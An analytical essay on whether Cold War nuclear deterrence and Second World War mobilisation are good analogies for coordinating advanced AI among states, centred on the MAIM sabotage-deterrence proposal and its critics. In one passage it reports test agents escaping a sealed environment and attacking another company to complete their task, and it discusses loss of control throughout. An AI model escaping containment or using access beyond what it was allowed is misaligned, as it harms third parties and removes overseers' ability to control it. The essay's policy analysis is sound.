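# Cold War deterrence and World War II mobilisation as analogies for international coordination on advanced AI

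## The two precedents and what an analogy can show

Advanced AI means today's most capable artificial intelligence systems and the more capable ones that researchers expect to follow. A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build it, and their governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Many people inside and outside those companies argue that states should coordinate by agreeing on limits, inspecting one another and perhaps pausing development for a time. Nobody has done this for AI, so they argue from history, and two episodes come up repeatedly. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other with nuclear weapons and later agreed to limit them. In the Second World War, states directed whole economies towards winning the war, and governments that deeply distrusted each other fought on the same side.

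### The Cold War nuclear standoff

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. Its monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan. British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive traces of the test on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still did not want to believe it, according to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that "the fearful engines of atomic might are not ours alone". *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age*, published in The National Interest in 2025, uses that speech as the starting point for its parallel with AI.

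Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. In time each superpower held forces that could survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, so starting a nuclear war would have meant national ruin, a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. In 1953 Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, compared the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, sees a passing resemblance between the scorpions and today's rival AI companies, and also between the scorpions and the United States and China.

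The balance nearly failed in October 1962, after the Soviet Union placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. American planners prepared an invasion without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear force on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. According to a September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika republished in Russian, the two governments were one or two decisions away from nuclear war.

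The superpowers also practised arms control, agreeing limits on weapons and on the activities that produce them. They set up a hotline for crises, banned some kinds of nuclear test and backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy had forecast that 15 to 25 states would have such weapons within a decade. Nine have them today, and no state has used one in war since 1945. McNamara notes in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that several of the treaties have collapsed in recent years.

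### Mobilisation and alliance in the Second World War

Mobilisation is a state's redirection of labour, industry, money and consumption to one urgent purpose. Britain began to ration food in January 1940. The change came to the United States after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. President Roosevelt set up the War Production Board the following month, and by the end of February 1942 the car makers had stopped building civilian cars and were converting their plants for military work. Governments controlled prices, rationed petrol and meat, conscripted men, drew women into the factories and paid for much of this with higher taxes and war bonds. The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, was part of this effort and connects mobilisation to Cold War deterrence.

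The alliance was as improvised as the war economy. The Soviet Union had signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in August 1939, and many British and American leaders regarded Soviet communism as a danger in its own right. Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941 made Moscow and London allies within weeks, and the United States sent both weapons, food and raw materials. This was a defensive coalition, meaning an alliance, often between rivals, that forms to defeat an urgent common threat. It held until the enemy surrendered, but soon afterwards it broke up and former partners became opponents in the Cold War.

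### The comparisons in use today

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not yet exist. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in a February 2026 speech that early versions could be a couple of years away. He also said that such a system would at some point run a major company better than any executive (reported in Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

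Loss of control means that an AI system pursues its own ends and people can no longer correct or stop it. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 of "model capabilities accelerating beyond developers' ability to control them", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. A milder failure had already occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get information for their task. The episode falls short of the full definition because the agents were still working on what OpenAI had asked of them.

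Officials and executives cite the precedents in public. In February 2025 the US Secretary of Energy, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", a remark quoted alongside several similar ones in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered a national programme of AI for science (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission'*, 2025). The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" and recalls that project's role in the victory of 1945. OpenAI's Sam Altman drew a different analogy from nuclear history. On 19 February 2026 he told a summit in New Delhi that the world may need "something like the IAEA" for AI, referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities (AFP, *OpenAI's Altman says world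 'urgently' needs AI regulation*, 2026).

Wright and Trump saw the atomic age as a reason to build faster, while Altman saw it as a reason to coordinate. The comparison alone therefore settles very little, because the conclusion depends on which part of the history a speaker picks and what the speaker takes it to prove.

### What scholars have drawn from the nuclear case

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that draw on the nuclear domain for lessons about AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for journal articles, preprints and policy reports in English, then followed up their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or regulation, including Cold War dynamics. She excluded works that engaged too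 thinly with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular military uses of AI.

She sorted the 43 by the problem they address. One group covers the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control. Grace (2015) studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret, and found that he had limited or ambiguous success. Ord (2022) looked at Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a secret lead, because even with security at that level, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Hatz's group on international security includes the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Writers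 in this group mostly avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, since AI has so many uses outside weapons.

The largest debates concern international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is a frequent model in these debates, and the main difficulty is verification, or checking that others comply. The remaining works concern domestic safety regulation and borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations, and often from those for aviation or finance as well. One proposal would have developers show in advance that their activities keep certain risks below a fixed threshold. Hatz finds the work on domestic regulation quite optimistic, perhaps because a national regulator does not need a rival power's consent.

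The authors largely agree on where the likeness lies. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, both have civil and military uses, both matter to the balance of power, and both could do harm on a global scale. They also agree on many of the differences:

- AI is software, while a bomb needs physical material.
- AI develops much faster.
- Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear work from early on.
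- Outsiders find it harder to monitor.
- Governments share no view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

Hatz's main claim is that an analogy can be useful despite such differences. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people say exactly how the AI contest differs. Nuclear history supplies warnings, some of which come from the differences themselves, as when a policy that worked for uranium fails for software because there is no comparable material to control. Past bold proposals also widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. These claims are plausible, but her selection rules favour them, because a scholar who decided that nuclear history had nothing to teach and therefore recommended nothing was unlikely to enter the sample.

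### The objection that AI is not a weapon

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the nuclear comparison as a basis for policy. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with applications across the whole economy, like electricity or the combustion engine, and is "not a weapon at all". Nuclear technology has peaceful uses too, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and matters between states mainly because of the bomb.

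Their account gives two further differences. First, a state cannot make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, so whoever controls those materials can shut others out, but AI has no equivalent input. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them on a large scale, better algorithms can partly make up for a shortage, and anyone can copy a finished model that its developer has released. Second, even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's strategic position, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful as it performs better.

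Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between civil and military work. A power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium. AI models have no such line, since the same system that helps chemists find a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

This objection is strongest against plans to copy the non-proliferation regime wholesale, which were Horowitz and Kahn's target. They would rather build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The objection is weaker against arguments from the scale of harm, because a technology need not be a weapon to cause a catastrophe. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), for example, bases the analogy on consequences rather than physics. Horowitz and Kahn also accept that a breakthrough in superintelligence might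 give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI all-or-nothing, as the bomb was, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people mean the AI systems now in use or a successor that may not arrive.

The objection also implies that states would need more in return for restraint on AI than for renouncing nuclear weapons. A state that renounced the bomb could keep its reactors, but one that renounced more capable AI might also give up medicines and economic growth. The objection does little to weaken the wartime precedent, because the steel, rubber, labour and factory space that governments redirected in the 1940s were also general-purpose.

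### Four uses of a precedent

People ask four different things of a precedent, and the evidence that would satisfy one of them will not do for another.

The least demanding use of an analogy is to show that something is possible. One treaty between Washington and Moscow is enough to refute the claim that hostile powers never accept limits on their most important weapons. The evidence has to show that the event happened and that it fits the description, and the second is usually harder to show. Hatz, citing Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), reports that between 1944 and 1951 people in power seriously considered placing atomic energy under an international body. This proves that such a plan can get a hearing, but not that states will carry one out, since they did not. Even something that has happened once may be very unlikely to happen again.

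Using a precedent as a template requires a much closer resemblance than using it to show that something is possible. Anyone who wants to copy the IAEA must show that AI resembles nuclear technology in each feature the agency's work depends on, beginning with material that inspectors can count. Pointing out that both technologies are powerful and have civil uses does not show this. Altman spoke of "something like the IAEA" and wanted a body able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances, so he may have meant only that such a body is possible. Listeners could easily think he was proposing the IAEA as a template.

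Explanation logically comes before either of these, though it seldom comes first in debate. The claim that the Non-Proliferation Treaty stopped the spread of the bomb is a causal claim about the past, and it needs historical evidence before anyone applies it to AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay disputes this claim. It argues that South Korea and Taiwan dropped their programmes under heavy American pressure, that Sweden and Switzerland dropped theirs because of the cost, and that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan went ahead regardless. If that is right, a copy of the treaty would leave out much of what limited the bomb's spread.

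Warnings also depend on explanations of why something failed, a point Hatz treats only briefly. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership, failed. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) blame a Soviet belief that the plan would lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe list growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. A fairer plan might have overcome the Soviet belief, but it would have done little about the other problems.

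Finally, a precedent can move people. Talk of the Manhattan Project stirs urgency and pride, the mushroom cloud stirs dread, and memories of rationing can make sacrifice seem honourable. Appealing to these feelings is legitimate, since governments need public support to act and AI has had no disaster like Hiroshima to create it. But the feelings need to be justified by evidence of how large and how near the danger from AI is, and whether the proposed action would reduce it, which history cannot supply. Emotion can also carry over bad habits along with good ones. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security, CISAC, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous turns of the arms race.

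### Checking the conditions one by one

When an analogy is used to show more than that something is possible, or to do more than convey a feeling, the test from here on is to list the conditions that made the precedent work and check each one against AI. A condition may hold, fail, or be missing now but within states' power to create. For example, nuclear rivals could learn fairly quickly when the other side had crossed the decisive line, because a test left traces in the air that filters could catch, as paper filters did in 1949. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nothing similar will probably reveal the first superintelligence, and recognition is likely to come slowly and amid dispute. So this condition fails unless someone devises a substitute for the filters.

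Some conditions are easy to miss because they never varied. Cold War strategists worried about accidents, mad officers and false alarms, but they did not have to consider whether the warheads would develop aims of their own. Nuclear security comes down to controlling people, as the same essay observes, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Historians who listed conditions from the nuclear record alone would miss this one.

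The lists of conditions are uncertain. Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactual, and Zaidi and Dafoe that the nuclear age is a single case with a possibly biased record. Nobody can observe the years after 1945 without the hotline or the bomb, and where two conditions were present throughout, nobody can tell from the record which of them kept the peace, or whether luck did. The record is also subject to selection bias, because if deterrence had failed in 1962, people would not now be recommending it. It helps a little to compare one crisis with another, states that gave up nuclear programmes with states that did not, or the several economies that mobilised after 1939. But these cases are not independent, since most of them involve the same few powers or the same war. If AI does not meet a condition, this therefore weakens the analogy only to the extent that there is evidence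 the condition mattered.

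## How nuclear deterrence worked and how it has been adapted to AI

Strategists set out the conditions for nuclear deterrence while governments were still building their nuclear forces, so we have less need to infer them from what happened later. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, argued that deterrence was possible but not automatic, and depended on how well a country's weapons would withstand an attack. Many politicians and commentators in the 1950s assumed that two nuclear powers would restrain each other simply because both had the bomb, which Wohlstetter thought was badly mistaken.

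The journalist Richard Rovere thought that even if the Russians had ten thousand nuclear missiles and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs on ten old bombers, only a madman would attack. He was assuming that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that even at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand almost anything outside the crater itself, each bomber had about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a Russian attack. Counting weapons in peacetime was therefore the wrong measure. A country needed second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that would survive a first attack and could still retaliate.

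### Why striking first stopped paying

Suppose two hostile states keep their nuclear bombers on exposed airfields. Whichever attacks first can destroy most of the other's bombers on the ground and suffer little in return. Even if neither wants war, each knows the other could do this, so in a crisis each has a reason to attack first. RAND's *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* warned that a fragile American force would make the Americans "rather trigger happy" and the Russians equally so, because striking first would be the only way to defend themselves.

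Now suppose that both states put enough of their weapons where an attack cannot reach them. An attacker could still kill tens of millions of people, but the surviving weapons would then destroy its own cities, leaving it far worse off than if it had done nothing. The other state also has less to fear from waiting. Because its missiles would survive an attack, it can take time to check whether a warning is false. Each side is therefore safer when the other side's weapons are safe. Leaders do not have to be kind or especially wise for this to work, but they do have to prefer their country's survival to its destruction and understand what would follow an attack.

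### What the threat depended on

Nuclear forces that could survive an attack were expensive. The *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* on the forces for 1968 to 1972 compared the ten-year costs of the Minuteman II, a missile in a fixed silo, and the Polaris, which submarines carried. A thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman II and $14.2 million on Polaris. But the measure that mattered was the cost of payload still usable after a heavy Soviet attack, and on that measure Polaris would have cost about half as much, at $31.8 million per thousand pounds against $62 million for Minuteman.

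Surviving an attack was only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force also had to operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. After an attack, its commanders had to be able to decide to retaliate and communicate that decision. The bombers or missiles then had to reach enemy territory, get through its defences and do serious damage despite shelters and evacuation. An enemy could study the whole sequence and attack its weakest step.

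To retaliate, a state must also know who attacked it. During the Cold War, the source of a large missile attack would rarely have been in doubt, because very few states had long-range missiles and radar could trace a missile back towards its launch site.

The threat had to be credible too. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, McNamara said that an aggressor must believe that the American capability was real and the will to use it unwavering. There was some reason to doubt the will, because destroying Soviet cities after an attack would not save American ones. The size of the threat made up for much of this doubt, since even a Soviet leader who thought retaliation unlikely had to consider a small chance of losing the whole country.

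Finally, the damage had to be more than the attacker would accept for any gain. McNamara's standard was damage that would leave the attacker's society "no longer viable in twentieth-century terms". American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and by his figures 400 of them reaching the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half of its industry. The United States could therefore lose four-fifths of those weapons and still carry out the threat, provided that the rest reached their targets. What counts as unacceptable also depends on what a country has already endured. Wohlstetter said that the few bombers likely to get through in Rovere's example would do very little harm compared with what Russia had suffered before.

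Deterrence was mutual only if the Soviet Union could make the same calculation about its own forces. McNamara told Johnson that the Soviets seemed to see American missiles as a possible first-strike threat and were putting their own into hardened, scattered silos in response. He rejected building defences strong enough to keep American deaths very low in any Soviet attack, because they would be very expensive and would probably fail. In 1972 the two governments limited missile defences by treaty. The balance depended on each side protecting its weapons and leaving its population exposed.

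### Why a rival would feel threatened either way

MAIM comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. Deterrence is one of the paper's three parts, and the other two concern keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and keeping the United States competitive.

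The authors are most worried about what they call an intelligence recursion. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defines this as fully autonomous AI research and development, rather than research in which AI assists people. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an interview with Kevin Frazier for the Lawfare podcast, Hendrycks described how it might look. A company that now has about 200 researchers might run 100,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research, each working at a hundred times human speed. A lead of a few months could then become one that no rival could close.

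The Center for AI Safety summarises the resulting dilemma in its *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it or lose control. If it keeps control, it can use the system against its rivals. It might locate their nuclear submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that works, and so take away their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, on which deterrence most depends. If the state loses control, the system endangers everyone, including the state's allies. A rival therefore has reason to stop the project even without knowing which will happen. Promises of good behaviour would not help much, since, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, an American assurance of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

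The dilemma leaves out the more ordinary possibility that the project works but produces nothing decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues include this possibility in a chart of possible outcomes of a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Each path depends on whether the project outpaces China, whether anyone sabotages it, whether its builders keep control and what they end up with. In the example they follow through, the United States gets ahead without being sabotaged and keeps control of a recursion, but gets neither superintelligence nor a superweapon from it. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing treats the attempt itself as a severe escalation. The example illustrates how a rival's fears can matter more than the project's results. Hendrycks and colleagues consider extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project and the death of all humanity the worst foreseeable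 one. Nobody has run such a project, so "typical" is their judgement.

### The ladder of responses

According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a threatened state would begin with the mildest of several responses, using espionage to learn how far the rival project had come. It could then turn to covert sabotage, which disrupts the work without revealing who did it, and after that to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. If these failed, some leaders might consider physically attacking the facilities, although the paper says this would probably be unnecessary. The most severe responses are threats against assets unrelated to AI, and wider hostilities.

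Most of the paper's practical proposals are meant to stop this from turning into a war by accident:

- Governments should make the ladder known in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the opening of a larger one.
- They should improve their means of espionage and cyberattack, so that they do not have to choose between doing nothing and using missiles.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities. The authors borrow this from the nuclear idea of city avoidance, under which each side aims at military sites and spares the population.
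- Rivals should let each other inspect projects, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only whether a site complies, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely serves ordinary customers.
- States should keep advanced chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, whom the threat of sabotage might not deter.

They also want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. A data centre that nobody could sabotage would upset the balance between AI powers, just as a working missile defence would have upset the nuclear balance. Hendrycks told Frazier that making AI companies secure against a superpower would take many years, damage their competitiveness and probably make the situation less stable. He compared the openness he had in mind to the Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory.

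MAIM requires each side's most valuable AI projects to remain easy to destroy, whereas mutual assured destruction (MAD) required each side's weapons to be hard to destroy. Both deliberately leave something exposed, but a government that exposes its data centres to rivals also exposes them to thieves and terrorists.

### Why the authors call it the default

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime because they expect it to arise without a treaty. They think states already have the motive and the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. Leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that burying them would be very difficult. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips has a few fragile links. Protecting all of this would take years and divert money from the race. A state that bids for dominance must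 therefore expect a rival to sabotage it before it succeeds. Once governments recognise this, they deter one another, even if they have never discussed it.

This is a forecast about how governments will behave once they take superintelligence seriously. Hendrycks told Frazier in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might end up, and did not claim that China was already thinking in these terms. Hendrycks and Khoja later separated two outcomes that the word "default" had covered. Without preparation, they expect unstructured pre-emption, in which frightened states attack on poor information. Their proposals for inspection and a published ladder are meant to make this steadier. A reader could accept their prediction of sabotage and still doubt that the proposals would make it safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, argues in *Refining MAIM* that states could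 neither define nor monitor the red lines well enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium is not viable. Under such a plan, governments would stop development now, or when tests showed that a system had a dangerous ability such as advanced hacking. They argue that armed forces want these abilities most, so a positive test might encourage a government to continue. A treaty without verification would not help, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would continue its own work. They conclude that states would break such a treaty unless it was backed by force.

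This argument is persuasive against a promise that nobody can check. It is much weaker against a halt with inspection and penalties, which is what serious advocates usually propose. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to accepting this when they write that wary rivals would be unlikely to agree to a halt without a robust way to detect and block violations, and that the tools of MAIM could provide one. The two ideas are therefore less opposed than the word "moratorium" suggests. They differ in whether states would agree on a limit and then enforce it, or threaten each other first and agree later.

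### How far the resemblance to MAD goes

Hendrycks told Frazier that he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, and that the two are similar because both involve shared vulnerability. The authors do not think that MAIM replaces MAD, since nuclear weapons would still exist. Under MAD, a state retaliates after its rival has attacked, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival's project is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which is a closer nuclear precedent than the standoff between the superpowers. The United States was trying to keep Iran from reaching a certain capability, whereas it had long accepted that the Soviet Union had the bomb and was only trying to prevent its use.

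For the same reason, they say, MAIM does not need all the conditions that MAD needed. No force has to survive a first strike, because the plan does not depend on retaliation. The victim also does not have to know who was responsible, because sabotage can ruin a training run whoever carries it out. This second point seems right for covert sabotage. But at the top of the escalation ladder, where a state threatens to damage other things its rival values, the rival has to know who is making the threat and what would end it.

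### Variants with more powers or with retaliation

In its simplest form MAIM involves two superpowers, but some variants let many states intervene. In one multi-sovereign version, governments would move most of the world's advanced compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems, into a few monitored sites under an international body. A minority of the member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut the sites down remotely. The strongest states would also keep the ability to attack the sites physically, in case someone captured the body. In a looser version, a coalition of middle powers would begin with economic penalties and keep military action in reserve as self-defence. Both versions give a say to countries that would suffer from a loss of control but have no leading AI company, but they also increase the number of governments that could start a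 conflict by misreading what they see.

Another variant adds retaliation for attacks on AI infrastructure, much as states deter attacks on their power grids. Hendrycks observed to Frazier that China could take down an American grid but does not, and that the United States would probably retaliate in kind. A government could give the same warning about its data centres. This would discourage reckless sabotage of ordinary AI services, and it resembles MAD more closely than the original proposal does. But it would also protect a state's bid for dominance, because rivals would fear punishment for stopping it. To avoid this, the state would have to promise to retaliate for some attacks and tolerate others, and persuade its rivals that it could tell them apart in a crisis.

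### An illustrative model

The following model is the author's own. Its numbers are arbitrary and are not estimates, but they help show how much each form of deterrence requires.

A government is considering a bid for superintelligence. If the bid succeeds, the government gains G. If a rival stops it, the government loses C. The probability of being stopped is p, and staying out of the race is worth zero. The expected value of bidding is then

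(1 − p) × G − p × C.

The government holds back when this is below zero, which happens when

p > G / (G + C).

Wikipedia's article *Deterrence theory* gives a more general version, in which the threatened cost must exceed the benefit after each is multiplied by its probability. The inequality above is the case with only two outcomes.

There are two ways to satisfy it. Deterrence by denial means threatening to make the act fail, which raises p. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm after the act, which raises C. Nakao (2019) draws the same distinction in *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, where denial affects the chance of defeating an aggressor and punishment affects the aggressor's costs.

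Suppose G is 10 and stopping a project takes three steps: the rival has to detect the project, be willing to act, and act effectively. If each step has a 0.8 chance of success, given that the earlier steps have succeeded, then p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51.

| What the bidder loses if stopped | C | p needed to deter | Expected value of bidding at p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the project | 5 | 67% | +2.3 |
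| The project and heavy further penalties | 30 | 25% | −10.5 |
| A nuclear-scale loss | 1,000 | about 1% | about −507 |

When the threatened loss is on a nuclear scale, a 1% chance of it is enough to deter, which is why MAD could tolerate so much doubt about whether a president would retaliate. If the bidder stands to lose only its AI project, the rival must be able to stop the project two times in three to deter it. That requires about an 87% chance of success at each of the three steps, so a rival that is only fairly good at all three falls short.

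Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues that is close to the case where C is low. The objection is that a state which gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If that were exactly true, C would be zero and only the certainty of failure would deter a state. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, among other things, that the bidder would also have to spend heavily on protection and would face further escalation if it persisted. In the model, both raise C. With G at 10 and p at 0.51, deterrence begins to work once C passes about 9.5, so the penalties do not have to be nearly as severe as nuclear retaliation.

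The result depends just as much on G, and two of the paper's premises have opposite effects on it. The first is that superintelligence could bring total dominance, which suggests a much larger prize. If G is 100 and C is 30, deterrence requires p to be 77%, so 51% is no longer enough. The second is that the builder might lose control. Suppose G is 10 again, but an unstopped project has a one-in-five chance of ending in a loss of control that leaves its own government 30 worse off. The expected prize falls to 2, and even with C at 5 the threshold drops to 29%, so the bid is no longer worthwhile. Convincing a government that it may not control what it builds could therefore deter it as effectively as better sabotage, although a government confident in its engineers will not lower its estimate of the prize.

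The variants also change the numbers. If two rivals each have a 0.51 chance of stopping the project and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%, which is enough to deter even when C is 5. In practice, they might share blind spots, or each might rely on the other to act. If retaliation for attacks on data centres halves the rival's willingness to act, from 0.8 to 0.4, p falls to about 0.26, which only just deters at a C of 30.

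A state that loses only its project can also try again. If it is undeterred and its odds stay the same, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. A state that had lost its cities in a nuclear war could not make a second attempt.

American planners in the 1960s could deter a Soviet attack without being able to stop it, as long as they made sure enough weapons would survive to destroy the Soviet Union. Under MAIM, the rival usually has to be able to stop the project itself, since most of the ladder consists of ways to make it fail and only the highest rungs threaten much beyond that. Because MAIM relies mainly on denial rather than on punishment, as MAD did, it needs a much higher chance of success each time.

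## Whether the conditions for deterrence hold for AI

Critics have questioned nearly every step by which sabotage is supposed to deter a bid for superintelligence. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the case for MAIM to three claims about a scenario in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He estimates the probability of each claim, given that the earlier ones are true.

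| Claim | Delaney's odds | Odds that it and all earlier claims hold |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | 70% |
| China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months | 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | 25% |

Based on the argument, he predicts that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. He also recommends that both countries advance slowly together while each can still sabotage the other, which he considers the safest likely path. His odds apply only to the prediction.

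Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. By his own definitions that chance is 42%, because the second claim already includes the delay. The difference, about 17%, is the chance that China attacks and the United States carries on, which is probably the most dangerous outcome. The odds also leave out the case where the threat works so well that China never has to attack, since the second claim would then be false even though deterrence had succeeded. These odds are one researcher's guesses, and he points out that the claims affect one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

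### Seeing a rival's progress in time

In the 1960s, analysts counted Soviet missile silos in photographs from American satellites. Satellites can also photograph visible parts of AI projects, such as data centres and power lines, but the photographs would not show that an existing data centre had started running a better algorithm.

In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on compute, chips and data centres as signs of progress, when new algorithms and model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent far less than American companies spent on their leading models and gave much of the credit to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations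 said that it had surprised them. Conversely, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and attack.

DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence than it first appears that a government could miss a rival's decisive lead. R1 came close to the best American models but did not surpass them, and DeepSeek published it openly. American officials had underestimated how cheaply a follower could catch up, which is a less serious failure than missing such a lead.

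Arnold also raises more practical difficulties. At least a dozen American companies work on the most advanced models, some of them at several sites, and a state that feared sabotage might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is. MIRI adds that developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they can extend a model's abilities considerably after training. Reading all the developers' messages would therefore leave a spy with the same uncertainty.

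Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology, and that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to get in. This is a good answer to the problem of hidden algorithms, because a spy inside a company's network can see algorithms that a satellite cannot, but it holds only while security stays poor. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level scale of security on which AI companies generally reach level two or three. Only level five would keep out a determined operation by a well-resourced state. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, grants that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than MAD. The commenter thinks this matters little while security is terrible and there are few leading data centres, but accepts that states will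 eventually have to deal with it.

Arnold also doubts that spies could work fast enough. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. They concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, though they blame the race itself for this.

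Faster research also means that a project advances further during each month that a rival delays. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman on possibly doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival needs three months to confirm that a recursion has begun and agree on a response. In that time, the project would make two and a half years of progress, measured at the old pace, if it did a decade of research per year, and thirty years of progress if it did a decade per month. A rival with several months might therefore have time to carry out an attack but not to establish that the attack is necessary.

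If takeoff is slow enough, Delaney notes, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, and China would have no reason to attack. MAIM's deterrence by sabotage therefore suits takeoffs that are neither very slow nor very fast, and nobody knows how likely those are. Delaney thinks a sudden jump would be surprising given the steady progress so far. He also reports that many influential people in China doubt that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. Beijing could therefore dismiss an American project even if it had excellent intelligence about it.

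### A line that both sides would recognise

Under MAD, each side threatened to punish a nuclear attack, which would be unmistakable. States that had agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons would cross a line by building one, and Wildeford and Delaney consider that line fairly clear as well. AI has no obvious equivalent. A government could enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, a tactic strategists call salami slicing, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

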